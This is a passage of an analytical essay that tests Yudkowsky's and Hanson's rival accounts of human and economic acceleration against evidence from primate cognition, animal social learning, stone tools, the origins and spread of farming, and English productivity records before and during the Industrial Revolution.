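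Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. He says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, although Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) puts it at roughly three times. Four chimpanzees still can't compete with one human, so Yudkowsky thinks that enlarging a single brain adds far more than letting several brains communicate. But the human in this comparison has a language and the know-how of thousands of generations, while the chimpanzees have no language for pooling what they know. It would be fairer to compare the chimpanzees with a person who had never learned anything from anyone else.

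The similarity of the two brains can also support Hanson's view. If they differ so little, something must have magnified a small difference into an enormous one, and accumulating culture could do that. Yudkowsky considers other explanations, without choosing between them, in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two imaginary observers of the first humans. Learning might compound during childhood, or slightly better abstraction might make the search for solutions much faster. Thinking might also have a threshold that a brain missing just one part would fail to reach.

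In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replies that chimpanzees had no way to gain once human culture had passed the threshold at which know-how accumulates. The neighbours of early farmers could learn to farm, and countries that industrialised late still gained a great deal, but chimpanzees could neither copy humans well enough to benefit nor do work that complemented human work. A comment under *Surprised by Brains*, apparently also by Hanson, adds that useful genes rarely cross between species, so the brain changes behind human culture could spread only as humans themselves spread.

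On this account, human dominance is mainly evidence that few innovations could pass between humans and chimpanzees. Even a very small advantage among the first humans could have left chimpanzees just as far behind, given enough time.

Yudkowsky also points out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson answers that people with low IQs can't either, and that we have no reason to believe their brains lack some special architecture. He thinks chimpanzees are clever enough for many simple jobs but, like most animals, refuse to take orders.

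### Apes and children on the same tests

Toddlers have had little time to absorb human culture, so comparing them with apes partly separates innate ability from learned knowledge. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were about two and a half years old, and the chimpanzees were ten on average. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but children did much better on social ones. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children were ahead only in social learning. Tomasello concluded that humans are not "generally smarter".

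Hanson's view predicts this pattern, but the tests may be too coarse to detect a difference in general reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found results largely comparable to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). Tests that barely separate monkeys from apes could easily miss a difference between apes and children. The human advantage in physical reasoning might also develop later in childhood, when it is hard to separate from the effects of teaching.

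In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues examined accumulation more directly by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. As *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains, longer sequences of actions produced better rewards, so a group could do better by building on what its members had already found. The advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often imitated and taught one another and shared rewards, and that the researchers saw none of this in the chimpanzees or monkeys.

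Dean and colleagues attribute the children's success to this combination of social abilities. But children may also have understood the box better, which would have made each solution easier to copy and teach. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the children had both advantages.

Chimpanzees can learn a better method from one another. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013), in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees straws to get juice through a small hole. Some dipped the straw in the juice and others sucked through it. Sucking was more efficient, and it spread from a chimpanzee that had invented it.

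Often, however, chimpanzees keep the method they know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of opening a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched until the experimenters made the old method considerably less efficient, after which most of those who had seen the quicker method adopted it. They had been able to learn it earlier but hadn't used it. A species can therefore fail to accumulate know-how even if its members can both invent and copy.

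### Skills that animals can learn but not invent

Two experiments from 2024 count against the view, once held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they can't work out for themselves. For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) placed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, put the ball in while holding the drawer open, and push it shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. They were clearly interested, since each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts inside.

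The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with a tiny brain. To reach sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab, which gave no reward, and then a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Training a demonstrator took about two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without receiving that extra reward.

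So an animal doesn't need a human brain, or even a large one, to copy a skill that it failed to invent. But these animals had no inventor of their own, so they had no solution to copy until people devised the tasks and trained the demonstrators. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on search.

But the copying was also unreliable. One chimpanzee learned after nine observations, while another watched 406 times without learning. Two thirds of the bees failed even when each had its own demonstrator. Such frequent failures could stop know-how from accumulating even in a more inventive species, which is what Hanson's view requires.

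In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman argue that accumulation and accurate transmission are unlikely to explain human success because neither is unique to humans. Humpback whale songs, for example, become more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). After considering seven other explanations, they favour the open-ended scope of human culture. Animal cultures affect a few kinds of behaviour, such as feeding and courtship, whereas human culture extends to an ever-growing range of activities.

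Their argument against copying is weak if there is a threshold, because complex know-how might then accumulate in only one of two species that both copy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the animal cases usually lack sustained increases in complexity, as one would expect below such a threshold.

Still, open-endedness involves more than accurate copying. According to the encyclopedia, it may depend on setting new goals, building complex ideas from simpler ones and reasoning by analogy. These abilities would probably have helped people invent at least as much as copy.

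### When stone tools became too complex to invent alone

Archaeologists can look for the time when tools became too complex for one person to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making different kinds of stone tools. To estimate what is possible without cumulative culture, they used the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced stone-workers and random flaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

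| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After about 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Well above at the upper end |

Some researchers conclude that hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives) probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of this between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. The later tools often had several parts, and attaching a stone point to a handle with adhesive is very hard to learn just by watching.

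These dates are probably too late. The inexperienced stone-workers had modern brains and had grown up around manufactured tools, so they may have worked out alone what an early hominin could only have learned from others. Stone also survives much better than wood or fibre. However, *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* supports the view that individuals could work out the earliest methods for themselves.

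*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that early hominins ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. But we would expect a continuous record whether people taught the skill to their children or each generation could easily reinvent it.

Stone tools provide clear evidence of cumulative culture only from about 600,000 years ago, but in Hanson's growth record the foraging era began about two million years ago. At one doubling every 230,000 years, the population would have doubled about six times before then, growing more than 60-fold. Culture may already have been accumulating in skills that left no trace, or the early growth may have had another cause, such as better brains or the settlement of new land. The population estimates are too poor for us to tell which.

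By then, brains had also grown to more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, which means much of the growth in brain size came before the clearest signs of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault nevertheless suggest that dependence on culture may have influenced brain size. Both could be true if simpler social learning favoured larger brains, which later made cumulative culture possible.

A study of a wider range of inventions supports this kind of feedback. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*, scored 103 prehistoric techniques and customs, from simple stone tools to burial and seafaring, on 19 ways people might have passed them on. They conclude that new techniques and more complex ways of transmitting them developed together. In their scenario, hominins could explain things to one another by 600,000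 years ago, perhaps with gestures and speech, and modern language emerged mainly between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

However, they inferred the ways of teaching from the techniques themselves. A technique that looks hard to learn will tend to score highly for teaching, so complexity and teaching should rise together in their data whichever came first. They asked other specialists, which makes the scores less arbitrary but doesn't remove this problem.

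### Population, contact and tools

Living people provide a different test because their brains are essentially the same everywhere. If population and contact explain why some societies have more complex tools, culture can change a great deal while the brain stays the same.

Cognition and Culture's *Article for December* (2016) describes two explanations of this kind. Henrich sought to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. Adam Powell and colleagues sought to explain, in 2009, why the more elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, appeared at different times in different regions.

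Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both explanations. Leiden University's *population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports their finding that no data link the emergence of modern behaviour to a period of population growth. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* notes that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, such as clothes and canoes, the reverse of what Henrich's formula predicts.

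Data from Pacific islands provide better support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd, compared the fishing equipment of ten island groups at the time of Western contact and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. It measured complexity by counting each tool's working parts. The writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which scored 16.

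Ten groups make a small sample, and better fishing equipment can feed more people, so better tools may partly explain the larger populations. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* also disputes the result and says the data from Oceania don't support the model.

Larger samples suggest that the relationship between population and tools depends on how people get their food. In 40 small-scale farming and herding societies, population size accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that differences in the risk of food shortages didn't explain this. Among hunter-gatherers, however, that risk predicts tool complexity better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which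 more than two thirds of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

This is a problem for anyone who explains the first human acceleration by population, since that acceleration happened among foragers. It is less of a problem for Hanson, who emphasises contact. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, hunter-gatherers live with many unrelated people and often move between camps. A forager may therefore learn from far more people than one named group contains, and few of these tests measured such contact.

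Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. In a study described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students to design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer. The students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 rounds and could see one another's designs and scores. The groups of 8 and 16 did best, with little difference between them. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and found that larger groups did worse.

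In an experiment with paper planes, designs improved over successive generations when people could study one earlier design, but not when they could study two or four. Even that improvement was no greater than people achieved by practising alone. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that too many examples may have overwhelmed people's memories.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* reports that learners did much better at tasks such as tying complex knots when they could learn from five people instead of one. More contact probably helps only if learners can recognise the best example and remember how to reproduce it, so the benefit of sharing depends partly on learners' mental abilities.

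### Which came first?

If better brains came first, individuals should have become better at solving problems before culture began to accumulate. Brains grew before 600,000 years ago, which fits this order. Stone tools improved slowly over the same period, but that doesn't rule out this order, because better brains could have helped hominins hunt or compete with one another even if they left no better tools behind.

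*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment in which humans and computer programs played a game about making virtual objects. Human reasoning was important in producing innovations, but groups still made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Better reasoning may have started the process, but it can't by itself explain technology too complex for any one person to invent.

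If better copying came first, brains might have grown later to store and use the accumulating know-how. The children's advantage in social learning fits this reading. However, people don't always need to copy accurately to build on earlier work. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015), chains of people made baskets for carrying rice. Those who could only examine finished baskets improved on them as much as those who could imitate or receive teaching. They could work out what they hadn't been shown because one can see how a basket works. It would be much harder to infer the recipe for an adhesive from a finished spear.

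The cultural brain hypothesis combines the two explanations. A larger brain can hold more know-how, and when there is more know-how to learn, larger brains become more valuable. In the simulation behind the hypothesis, large brains and social learning evolved together, which shows that this feedback can work. The hypothesis fits the evidence best, since neither copying nor reasoning seems sufficient alone. But it is also the hardest to refute, because it allows for either one to have changed first.

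The hypothesis also has to explain why the feedback took hold in humans and not in other clever, social animals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model with several barriers to cultural accumulation, which could explain why such accumulation is rare. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the decisive condition was social, because cooperation and movement between forager camps made teaching, invention and accurate copying all useful enough to evolve.

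Suppose a genetic change made hominins pay closer attention to what others were trying to do, and so copy them better. Yudkowsky could count this as a small change in architecture with enormous consequences, a change that no amount of knowledge would have given a chimpanzee. Hanson could count it as better sharing, because it affected growth through the spread of innovations. They would still disagree over how much it improved people's ability to invent.

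Apes raised among humans provide some evidence. Yudkowsky mentions Kanzi, who picked up skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount but remained far from human abilities, so exposure to human culture isn't enough without a human brain. His case doesn't show whether apes are limited mainly by their reasoning or by their copying.

More precise dates for changes in tools and brain size would help settle which came first, better copying or better minds. If tools became more complex in a population before its brains grew, copying probably came first, while the opposite order would suggest that better minds did. Genetic evidence might also show whether the changes that spread among early humans mainly affected speech and imitation or planning and memory.

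Neanderthals are a useful comparison because their brains were about as large as ours. Henrich suggests, according to Science News Explores, that they lived in smaller groups, which may have put them at a creative disadvantage. If their tools were simpler than ours only where they had little contact with others, that would support the sharing view. If their tools were simpler even where they had as much contact as modern humans did, that would point to a difference in their minds that brain size doesn't reveal.

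## What made farming and industry grow faster

Brains hardly changed when people took up farming and later industry, so both accelerations must have had other causes. Candidates include better sharing of innovations, larger populations, a milder climate and cheap coal. The order of events helps to choose between them. If better sharing caused an acceleration, innovations must have begun to spread faster before growth rose, or at the same time. Networks that developed later can't have started the acceleration, though they may have helped growth continue.

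### Seven separate beginnings

At least seven groups of foragers with no known contact developed farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, according to *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024). This happened in the Middle East, the Sahel, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. Modern humans had existed for about 200,000 years by then. The kind of network Hanson describes could have formed separately in each region, but something else would have to explain why such networks formed at least seven times in 7,000 years and never before.

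The end of the last ice age may explain why farming began when it did. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that farming could not have developed earlier. The ice-age climate was dry over large areas, the air held little carbon dioxide, and temperatures could change sharply within a decade or two. Sediments off California record swings of about 8°C during the ice age and about 2°C since. People need many generations to develop a way of life based on particular plants, and the climate changed too quickly for that. It became much more stable about 11,600 years ago. After that, they think, farming was bound to take over in the long run, because groups that got more food from their land grew and put pressure on their neighbours.

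This explains why nobody farmed earlier, but not why some regions began thousands of years before others. Much of western North America resembled the Middle East, yet people there were still foraging when Europeans arrived.

Matranga argues that farming began where the food supply varied most between seasons. Suppose a band can live on a hill or in a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, so σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, slightly more than the hill. A band that moves can spend July on the hill and December in the valley. A band that stays on the hill can store σ units of July's food for December and eat 1 unit in each month.

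If σ is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, moving provides 1.3 units of food in July and 0.9 in December, which is better than the 1 and 1 from settling. If σ rises to 0.6, moving provides 1.6 and 0.6. That is still more food in total, but in the model people lose more from hunger than they gain from plenty, so the band prefers to settle, eating less on average to avoid the hungry season. The skeletons of early farmers fit this prediction. They are shorter than those of foragers and show more joint disease, but they lack the lines that repeated childhood hunger leaves in bone.

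Across the world, farming began about 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier in places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C wider. When Matranga compares only neighbouring places, seasonal rainfall predicts early farming and seasonal temperature no longer does, so it is uncertain which kind of seasonality mattered. The archaeology of the seven regions is more direct evidence. Matranga made the same four predictions about each region and confirmed 22 of the 28. In the Middle East, north China and the Sahel, people settled down and stored wild food before they farmed. In Mexico, some farming came first, and in eastern North America people began to cultivate plants while still nomadic.

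In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson attributed the start of farming to a growing stock of knowledge about managing plants and animals. But the three clearest cases suggest that the climate first made settling worthwhile, and that much of this knowledge came later. Sharing still has a role in Matranga's account, because denser populations exchange more ideas and first crops, and so are more likely to assemble the set of techniques and seeds that makes further progress self-sustaining.

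Even then, progress was slow. About 11,000 years ago, people in the foothills of the Zagros mountains, in what are now Iraq and Iran, were gathering wild seeds, probably from the ancestors of wheat and barley. Two thousand years later, villagers at Jarmo in the same region were growing early domesticated varieties and processing them with much the same tools as the gatherers had used. Richerson and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that the speed of innovation, rather than of population growth, must usually have limited progress. A population can grow to fill the available land within centuries, so people were nearly always short of food and always had reason to find better methods. This counts against the idea that a sudden shortage of land caused farming. It fits Hanson's view that innovation was the limiting factor, but it doesn't show whether people were slow to invent or slow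 to share.

Some long-range exchange is older than farming, although Hanson supposes that farming made long-range trade possible. Before they farmed, foragers in the Levant had small amounts of obsidian, a volcanic glass, from sources in Anatolia hundreds of kilometres away. So if exchange made growth faster among farmers, it was probably because they exchanged more goods, or different ones.

### Whether growth rose when people began to farm

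Hanson's figures imply that growth became more than 250 times faster with farming. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly tested this in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), using 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains, so the number of dates from each period is a rough measure of the population at the time. They corrected for the gradual loss of older remains and fitted a growth curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, when everyone in the area was a forager. They then compared the resulting growth rate with published rates for other parts of the world.

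| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging era, in Hanson's figures | 0.0003% | 250,000 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| Early European farmers | about 0.04% | about 1,700 years |
| Farming era, in Hanson's figures | 0.08% | 900 years |

The foragers grew as fast as the farmers. If these rates are right, most of the jump in Hanson's figures happened among people who did not farm. Cutting the doubling time from 250,000 years to 1,700 makes growth about 147 times faster, while a further cut to 900 years makes it less than twice as fast. Zahid and his co-authors conclude that the global climate or human biology, rather than ways of getting food, set the pace of long-run growth.

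The size of the whole jump is also uncertain. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites an older estimate that the ice-age population grew by 0.001 to 0.003 percent a year. At that rate, it would have doubled every 23,000 to 69,000 years, and the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado would have grown only about 14 to 41 times as fast as their ice-age ancestors. Growth must have accelerated at some point. If the population had always grown at the later rate of 0.04 percent a year, the billion people alive in 1800 would have descended from a handful about 50,000 years earlier, when the real population was certainly larger.

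But equal growth rates can have different causes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that most foraging peoples whom anthropologists have counted grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At 3 percent, the upper end of the range for recent foragers, a hundred people would become billions within 2,000 years. Tax records show that the Sámi population in northern Norway and Finland instead grew by 1 to 3 percent a year for a few decades and then crashed, sometimes because of war and sometimes because game ran short.

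To see whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such cycles, Tallavaara and Jørgensen drew 5,000 dates from a simulated population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years. The resulting curve showed none of the cycles. It followed the long-run average population, which depended on how much food the environment produced. They conclude that forager populations can't keep growing for long unless their environment becomes more productive.

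On this reading, foragers in Wyoming and Colorado increased because the land could feed more of them as the ice age ended. Their numbers did level off and then decline between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, although the record for North America as a whole shows no such interruption. Farmers could keep raising the yield of the same land by improving their crops and methods. Zahid's result therefore removes much of the sudden jump in growth, but leaves open Hanson's question of why farming populations kept growing after the climate had stopped improving.

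Growth rates averaged over long periods can also hide a large one-off gain in population. In Britain, the number of dated remains rose steeply when cereal farming arrived around 4000 BC, and in several parts of Europe the first farming populations boomed and then collapsed. This looks like a level effect, in which a region's population rose to the number farming could feed and any lasting rise in the growth rate was much smaller than the initial boom.

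In at least one region, the population grew before farming began. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel's study of more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. The population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants about 5,000 years ago, so neither crops nor trade in seeds can have caused that growth. This fits the scale view better, though a more productive environment could also have caused the growth.

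### How farming spread

Farming spread slowly. Barley and wheat from the Middle East advanced into Europe at about one kilometre a year, judging by the first signs of farming at 750 sites that Matranga uses. At that pace, they moved only about 900 kilometres in the time the farming population took to double, by Hanson's estimate. Wheat reached China around 2500 to 2000 BC, roughly 6,000 years after people domesticated it. So farmers had begun to multiply long before a network linked them across Asia. Exchange over shorter distances worked earlier, and crops from different parts of the Middle East soon appeared together in the same villages.

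The advance into new land shows how readily farming passed from farmers to foragers. It doesn't measure how quickly a better variety passed between existing farmers, which matters most for Hanson. Ancient DNA gives fairly clear evidence of how farming passed to foragers in Europe. Modern Europeans get 10 to 15 percent of their ancestry from European foragers. That share would be zero if farmers had simply replaced the people they met, and much higher if foragers had taken up farming by copying it.

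LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, combined the DNA with simulations of the expansion. Earlier estimates, based on speed alone, had attributed between 0 and about 40 percent of the speed to foragers copying farmers. In the new model, copying had almost no effect. According to Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration*, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, and less than 3 percent of mating was between the two groups. Farming spread mainly because farmers had children who moved on to new land.

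*Local increases in admixture with hunter gatherers followed the initial expansion*, which modelled DNA from 67 prehistoric people, found that farmers and foragers mixed more in each part of central Europe after the farmers had arrived there. The farming population was by then about five times as large as the foraging one, so the foragers who joined it had little influence on how fast farming advanced.

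The speed of the takeover also varied. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three regions. In each region, farmers began at about a seventh of the foragers' numbers.

| Region | Time until farmers outnumbered foragers | Time until foragers disappeared |
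|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

These dates are rough. Each region had only 58 to 102 radiocarbon dates, and the model assumed that farmers would eventually prevail. In more than half of the simulations that fitted the Danish data, some foragers remained at the end of the study period.

The spread of farming to Denmark is hard for the sharing view to explain. From about 5200 BC, the northern limit of farming stayed south of Denmark for more than a thousand years. Foragers and farmers were in contact for much of that time, but farming spread north only after about 4000 BC, when farmers themselves moved. The Danish foragers could presumably have obtained seeds and animals, which Hanson thinks spread more easily than skills. But unlike people who already farmed, they would have had to change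 where they lived, how they worked and what they ate to use them.

Hanson's idea is therefore most plausible as an explanation of how established farmers kept improving their crops, though none of this evidence measures how fast varieties passed between farmers or whether that speed rose before growth did. A change in climate better explains the start of farming, because it accounts for farming's seven separate beginnings and for population growth among people who never farmed.

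### When English productivity began to grow

The evidence for industry is much better, because English records of wages and prices go back to the Middle Ages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity, which is how much people can produce with given amounts of land, labour and equipment. In the simplest version of their model, the wage is proportional to:

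A / L^α

Here *A* is productivity, *L* is the number of workers and α (alpha) measures how much production depends on land. When more workers share the same land, each produces less, so wages fall. If α were one half, a plague that killed half the workers would raise wages by about 41 percent without any improvement in technology.

In England, plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. Later in the seventeenth century, the population grew without the fall in wages that the old pattern implied, which means productivity was rising.

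| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% | – |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% | about 350 years |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% | about 140 years |

The first row is consistent with farming economies still improving slowly. A population that doubles every 900 years, as in Hanson's farming era, needs productivity growth of only about 0.4 percent a decade in this model, which is well within the range. The starting date is also less certain than the table suggests. The most likely date is 1600, but the simple version of the model gives only a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680.

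If growth did begin around 1600, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 came too late to have started it. The revolution, the most famous political explanation for growth, made the Crown share power with Parliament, and many economists credit the secure property rights that followed with starting growth. But productivity rose by about a third between 1600 and 1680, and grew only slightly faster afterwards. Bouscasse and his co-authors suggest looking at changes nearer to 1600, such as the Reformation, the end of feudalism, wider literacy and the growth of overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Innovations also spread through migration, one of the oldest ways of sharing them, as skilled workers fleeing religious persecution on the Continent settled in England and brought their techniques with them.

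The second acceleration, after 1810, had much to do with coal. Before industry, energy came mostly from land, which grew the wood for fires and the food for workers and animals. Coal-burning steam engines reduced this dependence. The estimates put α, the weight of land in production, at 0.54 before 1760 and 0.29 in 1860. At the earlier value, doubling both the workers and the equipment on the same land raised output by about 38 percent, and at the later value by about 64 percent. If α had stayed constant, productivity would have had to grow by 16 percent a decade after 1800 to explain the observed growth in output. So a large part of the acceleration in output came from easing the land constraint, and less of it than historians once thought came from a general rise in the pace of improvement.

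### Whether farming societies led the way

In *A History Of Foom*, Hanson places the first burst of industrial-era productivity in farming and credits it to societies of experimenting farmers. The first claim has some support. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that productivity in English farming was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues put the rise for the whole economy at 95 percent. The two estimates use different methods, and Allen's covers only a few dates, but farming evidently did at least as well as the rest of the economy.

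Patrick Wallis and colleagues, whom Bouscasse and his co-authors cite, found that output per worker began to rise in farming, industry and services at about the same time, around 1600. The share of workers in farming also began its long fall then, as one would expect if farms were feeding more people with fewer workers. But that fall doesn't show that farming improved before the other sectors.

The agricultural societies were founded far too late to have started the acceleration in farming. Scottish landowners founded the Society of Improvers in the Knowledge of Agriculture in 1723, and the Bath and West Society, one of the best known in England, dates from 1777. Looser networks existed earlier. In the 1640s and 1650s, Samuel Hartlib circulated letters and pamphlets on husbandry from London, including accounts of how Flemish farmers grew clover and turnips. Even Hartlib was active a generation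 after the most likely starting date, but that date is uncertain enough that his network might have helped start the acceleration.

Hanson's later guess, networks of experts who wrote to one another in Latin, fits the timing better because European scholars were already exchanging letters and books across borders in the sixteenth century. The scientific journals that first gave him the idea began only in 1665, so they could have contributed to the faster growth after 1810 but not to the slow growth that began two centuries earlier.

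### Useful knowledge, high wages and craft skill

Joel Mokyr is the historian whose views come closest to Hanson's. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. A brewer who knows no chemistry can follow a good recipe but will struggle to improve it except by luck. When people understand why a technique works, they can adapt it to new uses and avoid experiments that are bound to fail. Mokyr argues that both kinds of knowledge became much easier to obtain during the eighteenth century. Societies, public lectures, technical dictionaries and letters put scientists in touch with manufacturers, who could find out what others already knew before starting work on a problem.

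In this account, easier access to knowledge leads to more invention as well as wider use. Mokyr also thinks the change depended on a new belief that people could improve their condition by studying nature. Sharing is therefore one part of the explanation, and a supporter of the optimisation view could point out that better ways of testing ideas are another.

Allen gives a different explanation in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with coal or equipment paid for themselves in Britain and often nowhere else. His best example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. In the paper *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2009), he calculated that a jenny returned about 38 percent a year on its cost in Britain and 2.5 percent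 in France, and would have lost money in India. By about 1790, Britain had some 20,000 jennies and France had 900.

The French were slow to adopt the jenny even though they knew about it. An English manufacturer's son had brought it to France by the early 1770s, and the government encouraged its use. If Allen's figures are right, adoption was slow because the jenny hardly paid in France, and better communication would not have changed that. But his figures are open to dispute, because *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) found that most English hand spinners earned very little, so there was less to save by replacing them.

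Allen's theory also depends on the earlier growth. He attributes Britain's high wages to its commercial success in the seventeenth century, so high wages can't be what started growth around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues find that such wages could last because the population responded very slowly to income. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. A few centuries of modest improvement could therefore keep wages well above subsistence until machines became worth inventing.

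The same slow response explains why earlier bursts of prosperity, as in ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch golden age, could last for generations and still end. Britain could have followed the same path after using up the gains from coal. Mokyr's argument is strongest in explaining why it didn't, because wages and fuel prices can explain why inventors turned to particular machines, but they don't easily explain why improvement continued for two centuries, in industries that used little coal and in countries with quite different wages.

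*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares how English counties developed between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew fastest in counties that began with low wages and many workers with mechanical skills, such as makers of clocks and tools. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. This is the reverse of what Allen's theory seems to predict, but it doesn't refute the theory. Allen compares Britain with other countries, and wages that were low for England could still have been high for Europe. Coal could also matter greatly to the country as a whole while explaining little about the differences between counties, because canals carried it and every county could use machines that coal had made possible.

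The need for craft skill also complicates the view that better sharing sped up growth. An apprentice learned to file metal accurately by working beside a master for years, much as foragers learned to make stone tools. If ideas could reach every county but only some counties had people able to build the machines, skill was scarcer than ideas, and faster networks would have raised output only where workers had already been trained in this slow, local way. Hanson argues that a machine can spread an innovation to people who run it without learning how it works. The people who make and repair the machine still have to learn that.

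### Four tests of sharing

Evidence from France links access to technical knowledge with faster growth. The *Encyclopédie*, edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, described crafts and machines in detail, and records survive of how many people in each city subscribed to a cheaper edition in the late 1770s. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) compared subscribers per head with each city's later growth. Cities with more subscribers grew faster once France began to industrialise, but not before. Literacy was higher in richer places but didn't predict which of them would grow. A survey of firms in the 1840s may explain the faster growth, since it found that firms in places with more subscribers were more productive in industries where technology was changing rapidly.

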